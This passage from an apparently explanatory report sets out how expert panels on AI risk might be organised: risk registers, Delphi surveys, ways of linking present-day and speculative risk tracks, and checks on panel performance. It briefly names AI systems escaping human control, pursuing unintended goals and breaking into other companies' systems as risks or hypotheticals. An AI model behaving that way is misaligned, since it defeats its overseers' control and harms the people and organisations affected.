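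Kemp and colleagues also did not want anyone to study extremes in isolation. Much of their research agenda concerns risk cascades, in which one harm sets off a series of others, and they warn of latent risks, which stay dormant until conditions change. Distrust of health authorities could be a latent risk of AI that is manageable until a pandemic makes it deadly. A speculative track that followed their approach would have to examine how much people trust those authorities today before estimating how many people a new virus might kill.

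## Connecting the tracks and checking that the design works

Somebody on a divided panel has to look for links between the tracks, which takes time that an undivided panel can spend on other things. Before planning how to join two tracks, an organiser should therefore consider the main alternative, a single register of present and speculative risks that the experts assess by one method.

### One register for every risk

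Sætra and Danaher want AI researchers to adopt the risk analysis that companies already use. Analysts estimate how likely each event is, how much damage it would do, and how much the risk could fall with better controls. They then place the risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact. In Sætra and Danaher's illustration, human extinction through runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias has a lower impact but is almost certain. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, so taking extinction seriously doesn't mean neglecting bias.

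Sætra and Danaher distinguish between evaluating a risk and the politics of risk. Someone who is sure that talk of AI escaping human control helps AI companies avoid regulation has taken a position on a political question, but still hasn't evaluated how likely AI is to escape. With a register, critics of extinction warnings can make the precise objection that others overestimate the risk, and those others can reply. Sætra and Danaher concede that this won't satisfy everyone. Some critics regard quantifying a risk as political, because it lends weight to futures they don't want.

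Those critics have a point, since the arithmetic can determine the ranking before the experts discuss it. If an existential catastrophe killed 8 billion people, the final forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project would give 9.6 million expected deaths for the sceptics (0.12%) and 1.6 billion for the concerned group (20%). A register that multiplies likelihood by impact would rank extinction above most present-day harms even if it used only the sceptics' figure, but a matrix that sorts risks into broad bands might put it in the middle.

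*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a single register for AI. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts assessed 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

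| Risk, if nobody adds new safeguards | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Separate tracks could not have produced this comparison. False information, which is already a problem, has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower chance of catastrophe. The experts also thought that environmental harm would still have a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the same figure as for weapons and cyberattacks.

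The common scale is also the survey's main weakness. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. Treating these deaths and losses as equal values a life at $100,000, which few people would accept. An expert who gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking only of money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. They also left possible harm to AI systems themselves out of their main charts, because their scale didn't cover it and the experts found the question confusing.

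A register doesn't reveal links automatically either. Saeri and colleagues note that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions are connected, but their list required separate labels. The UK has long experience with registers, and its *National Risk Register* rates the likelihood and impact of dangers from terrorism to severe weather. Yet the public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic found that British risk assessments had paid too little attention to connected risks and their "domino effect" and had failed to appreciate long-term risks, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024). In July 2025 the UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which assesses 26 medium- and long-term risks separately from the register of acute ones and ends with a cross-cutting analysis.

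### Where probabilities strain

Ordinary risk analysis works best for events that have happened often enough to count. For unprecedented events, a single probability can hide how little the expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. From those faces, a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is one in three, but the true probability could be as low as one in six, if the unseen faces are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lower bound "belief" and the upper bound "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

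He suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence that the event will happen (C) and that it won't (N), as well as asking for the probability. The remainder is ignorance, and the implied probability is C / (C + N). Suppose two experts both put the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.0005, but one puts the evidence against it at 0.4995 and the other at 0.0015. Their probabilities are then 0.1% and 25%. They should discuss the evidence against, since that is where they disagree, but they couldn't learn this from the probabilities alone.

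The extra questions don't make the answers accurate, and the established rules for combining the answers can give very different results. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% certainty to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One rule gives a combined plausibility of about 4%, another 32%. A panel should therefore print the experts' answers side by side without combining them.

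A single register is better if the panel has to advise on which risks should get money first, because that requires comparing them. It also suits a panel too small to fill two tracks. A larger panel that mainly synthesises research can have two tracks draft the entries and use one register as a shared index of risks.

### The procedure in seven steps

1. Before appointing anyone, decide whether to split the panel at all.
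2. If so, choose the weakest separation that solves the stated problem.
3. At the first meeting, give every risk an owner.
4. Exchange outlines between the tracks, and later first drafts.
5. Screen the possible links between risks in different tracks.
6. Write joint sections on the most important links.
7. Write the summary by rules that the panel settled at its first meeting.

For the first two steps, the organiser should write one sentence stating the problem that the separation is meant to solve. This usually suggests a design.

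| Problem | Weakest separation that solves it |
|---|---|
| Readers need to know which risks to fund first | None; use a single register |
| Members quarrel in meetings | None at first; try a neutral facilitator |
| Documented and possible harms need different evidence | Separate chapters |
| One group keeps weakening the other's findings | Separate subgroups |
| One subject needs a different mandate or timetable | Separate bodies |

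The third step requires a named owner for each risk, so that people know whom to contact about it. The owner makes sure that someone writes the entry, watches for new evidence and applies the panel's rules for moving claims between tracks. To find risks it has missed, the panel should compare its list with one from outside. The list by Saeri and colleagues is a good one to start with because its 24 categories come from a review of 74 earlier frameworks.

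Owners are less useful for risks that spread across many subjects. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop putting a single lead department in charge of preparing for whole-system emergencies. It wanted the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, to lead this work and monitor the other departments. Similarly, a panel needs an owner for each risk and someone, such as a chair, responsible for the links. Separate bodies can list the owners in a memorandum like the one the Carnegie and Oxford proposal recommended.

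The best evidence on the next three steps comes from climate science. In early 2022, staff and leaders of the IPCC's physical science group surveyed the authors and review editors of its latest report, and 152 of 234 replied. The group had reorganised the report to combine different kinds of evidence within chapters. In *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey*, Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023) report that 84% of those who answered the question thought the new structure suited the assessment well. They were judging their own work, but they also described problems. Coordination between chapters failed when authors started too late, when nobody was clearly responsible for a topic or when personalities clashed. Different terminology and staggered timetables hindered coordination between working groups.

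The tracks should exchange outlines and definitions before anyone writes a chapter, because an author can change an outline in minutes but will probably defend a chapter that took months. Regular contact between the chairs also helps. The IPCC's working group co-chairs now meet monthly, according to the UN Foundation.

The surveyed authors said that coordination worked best when a named facilitator organised the calls, kept to a timetable and recorded decisions. They also valued having boxes in the report where authors from several chapters wrote together about shared topics. But integration made some topics, such as the evaluation of climate models, harder to find because it spread them over several chapters. An AI panel should therefore add joint sections while keeping the tracks' own chapters intact. Each joint section should follow the idea of critical bridging and state what its authors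 still disagree about.

### Rules for the summary

Some readers will see any order of risks as a ranking. Ordering risks by the number of people harmed so far puts every present-day harm first, while ordering them by the worst plausible outcome puts the speculative risks first. It is fairer to organize the summary by subject, such as work, security or health, and to cover what has happened in each subject before what might follow. Readers can then see which claims rest on records and which on inference, and neither track's risks are all listed before the other's.

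The panel should also guarantee each track a share of the word count. It might reserve 40% for each and leave the last 20% for joint findings. The right shares depend on how much weight the members give to present victims, future people and uncertain evidence, so no evaluation of the risks can determine them. This is the politics of risk in Sætra and Danaher's sense, and the members should vote on it openly and publish their reasons. They may find it easier to agree before they have drafts to protect.

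The summary shouldn't combine the two tracks' judgements into a single score. For each main risk, it can give the range of estimates and the strength of the evidence for and against. If governments insist on a ranking, the panel can publish two, one by harm already documented and one by the worst plausible outcome, and a risk that ranks high on both would be hard to dismiss.

### An illustration with 24 members

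This example uses assumed numbers to show how much work the procedure might take. A panel has eight members in the present-day track only, eight in the speculative track only and eight who serve on both. Each track has six risks, and any risk in one track could be linked to any risk in the other, which gives 36 pairs.

The eight shared members screen the pairs. Each of them gives every pair 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions:

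- Can someone describe the link step by step?
- Is there evidence for its weakest step?
- Would the link change an estimate or a decision?

"Criminals use AI to break into companies" and "an AI-powered attack disables a country's power supply" might get five points out of six, because the attackers could use some of the same tools. Sexual deepfakes and loss of control might get none. The shared members then meet and choose six pairs. They publish a one-line reason for rejecting each of the other 30, and any panel member can ask them to reconsider a rejected pair.

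Two authors, one from each track, write up each link together, so 12 of the 16 single-track members are joint authors. Six of the shared members facilitate one section each, and the remaining two draft the summary.

| Added task | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a second set of track meetings | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| Scoring 36 pairs at five minutes each | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Choosing six pairs | 8 | 2 | 16 |
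| Reading the other track's outlines and drafts | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Writing six joint sections | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Facilitating the joint sections | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Discussing the results with the whole panel | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| Total | | | 556 |

The average is about 23 hours per member, but a joint author has 28 extra hours of work and a single-track member who isn't a joint author has eight. Even a joint author's share is less than either group typically spent on the 2023 forecasting project. Without screening, the panel would need 36 joint sections, and the writing alone would take 1,440 hours.

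The estimate could easily be too low. If each joint author needed 40 hours instead of 20, the total would rise to 796. In *Back to basics for the IPCC*, Slade, Pathak and colleagues, who worked in support of the reports, recall that authors gave far more time than they had expected during the IPCC's last cycle. They cite a warning from the heads of the working groups that a significant number of authors would not take part again or recommend it to others. An organiser should tell candidates about the joint work before they accept, and pay them for it if possible.

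Screening pairs could also miss catastrophes that need three or more harms to reinforce each other. The 12 risks form 180 groups of three that include both tracks, which is too many to score. The panel could instead use its final discussion to follow one scenario through several risks and note where the chapters offer no help.

A panel of 12 should first drop the separate subgroups and the second set of meetings. Everyone can then read every chapter, each member can own one risk, and two members can score the pairs. With three joint sections instead of six and no separate facilitators, the added work falls to about 150 hours, or 12 to 13 per member. If that is still too much, the panel should replace the joint sections with a paragraph on each link. A panel of any size should keep the list of owners and the rules for the summary, because they add almost no work.

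### Signs that the design is failing

An organiser can watch for five signs while the panel is still working or between its reports. The thresholds are suggestions.

| Sign | How to measure it | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Risks without an owner | Compare the list of owners with an outside list of risks | A risk has no owner and no published reason for leaving it out |
| Few citations between tracks | Count each chapter's references to the other track's findings | A chapter has none |
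| One track crowded out of the summary | Count the words and main findings from each track | A track falls five percentage points below its agreed share |
| No risk ever reclassified | Log every review of a claim and its result | Two reports in a row have no changes |
| Views of the other side unchanged or worse | Survey members before and after | Low ratings have not risen, or any group's ratings have fallen |

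Citations are easy to count but also easy to add for show, so it helps to check whether authors work on each other's chapters too. In the IPCC's physical science report, 58% of the authors also contributed to a chapter other than their own. Links to the other working groups were much weaker, with 33 of the report's 615 contributing authors also serving as authors on the report on impacts, and only eight on the report on limiting climate change. For citations, Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship suggests comparing the share that goes between tracks with what chance would produce. If two tracks had equally many findings and authors cited them regardless of track, half of the panel's internal citations would be to the other track. The real share will be lower, since people mostly cite work on their own subject, but it should rise between the first draft and the last.

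One member of each track should compare every summary sentence about that track with the chapter it came from, and list any change in certainty or severity. Counting words can't detect a summary that mentions a finding but weakens it.

An empty log of reclassifications may be correct if the panel has worked for only a few months. After two yearly reports it would be suspicious, given how quickly AI-assisted cyberattacks went from being forecast to being documented. An outside expert could then pick ten claims at random and check each against the evidence the panel said would lead it to reclassify that claim.

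### A survey before and after

To find out whether members' views of the other side change, someone has to ask about those views before the members meet. The IPCC survey went out about six months after governments had approved the report's summary, so it could measure how satisfied respondents were but not whether their views had changed. It also missed many of the people with most reason to complain. Connors and colleagues point out that authors who had stopped contributing probably didn't answer. Africans made up 9% of the selected authors and editors but 3% of the respondents.

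A survey for an AI panel could have four parts:

- Members estimate the probability of three risks from each track, and rate the evidence for and against each one.
- They guess the other track's median answers.
- They summarise the other track's best argument in 100 words, and two members of that track grade the summary without knowing who wrote it.
- They rate from 1 to 7 how much the other track's risks deserve the panel's time, and how willing they would be to work with its members again.

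Members should answer the same questions anonymously before the first meeting, after the last, and six months later. A private code can link each member's answers, and anyone who leaves early should get the questions on leaving. Members who serve on both tracks can answer about each.

Better guesses, better summaries and higher ratings would count as success even if the estimates hardly moved, as happened in the 2023 forecasting project. The other side should do the grading. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results noticed that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out.

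With only 24 members, the survey could reveal a large change but not a small one. It also couldn't show that the design caused a change. For example, if AI agents broke into another company's systems halfway through, everyone's answers might shift whether they worked in tracks or not.

### Comparing split and joint drafting

Researchers would have to compare groups that work at the same time to separate the effect of the design from that of events. They could recruit 96 experts and form 16 groups of six, each with three members who lean towards AI ethics and three who lean towards AI safety. Eight groups, chosen by lottery, would draft everything together. In the other eight, the two halves would draft separately and combine their texts only at the end. All the groups would get the same sources, the same six risks and six weeks to write ten pages with a two-page summary.

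Before the groups started, outside specialists would list which links between the risks the sources supported. Graders who didn't know how a group had worked would count how many of these links the group found and check whether its summary represented both kinds of risk fairly. The researchers would also record hours and arguments, and give everyone the before-and-after survey.

If separation works as its supporters hope, the split groups should report less friction and think at least as well of each other afterwards. If its critics are right, the split groups should find fewer links. Both could be true, and an organiser would then know roughly how many links are missed in exchange for a calmer process. If the split groups found just as many links, the case for joint sections would be much weaker.

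Members of a group influence each other, so the researchers would be comparing eight groups with eight, which is a small sample. They could reliably detect only a very large difference, about one and a half standard deviations. Six weeks with volunteers also can't reproduce the pressure of writing a report that governments will read.

A real panel could run a smaller pilot. In the 24-member example, a lottery could choose three of the six links for joint drafting. For the other three, each track would write its own account and a facilitator would merge the two. Outside reviewers would then grade all six without knowing which method produced each one. A comparison of three links with three others would prove very little, but the results could be pooled if several panels used the same grading form.
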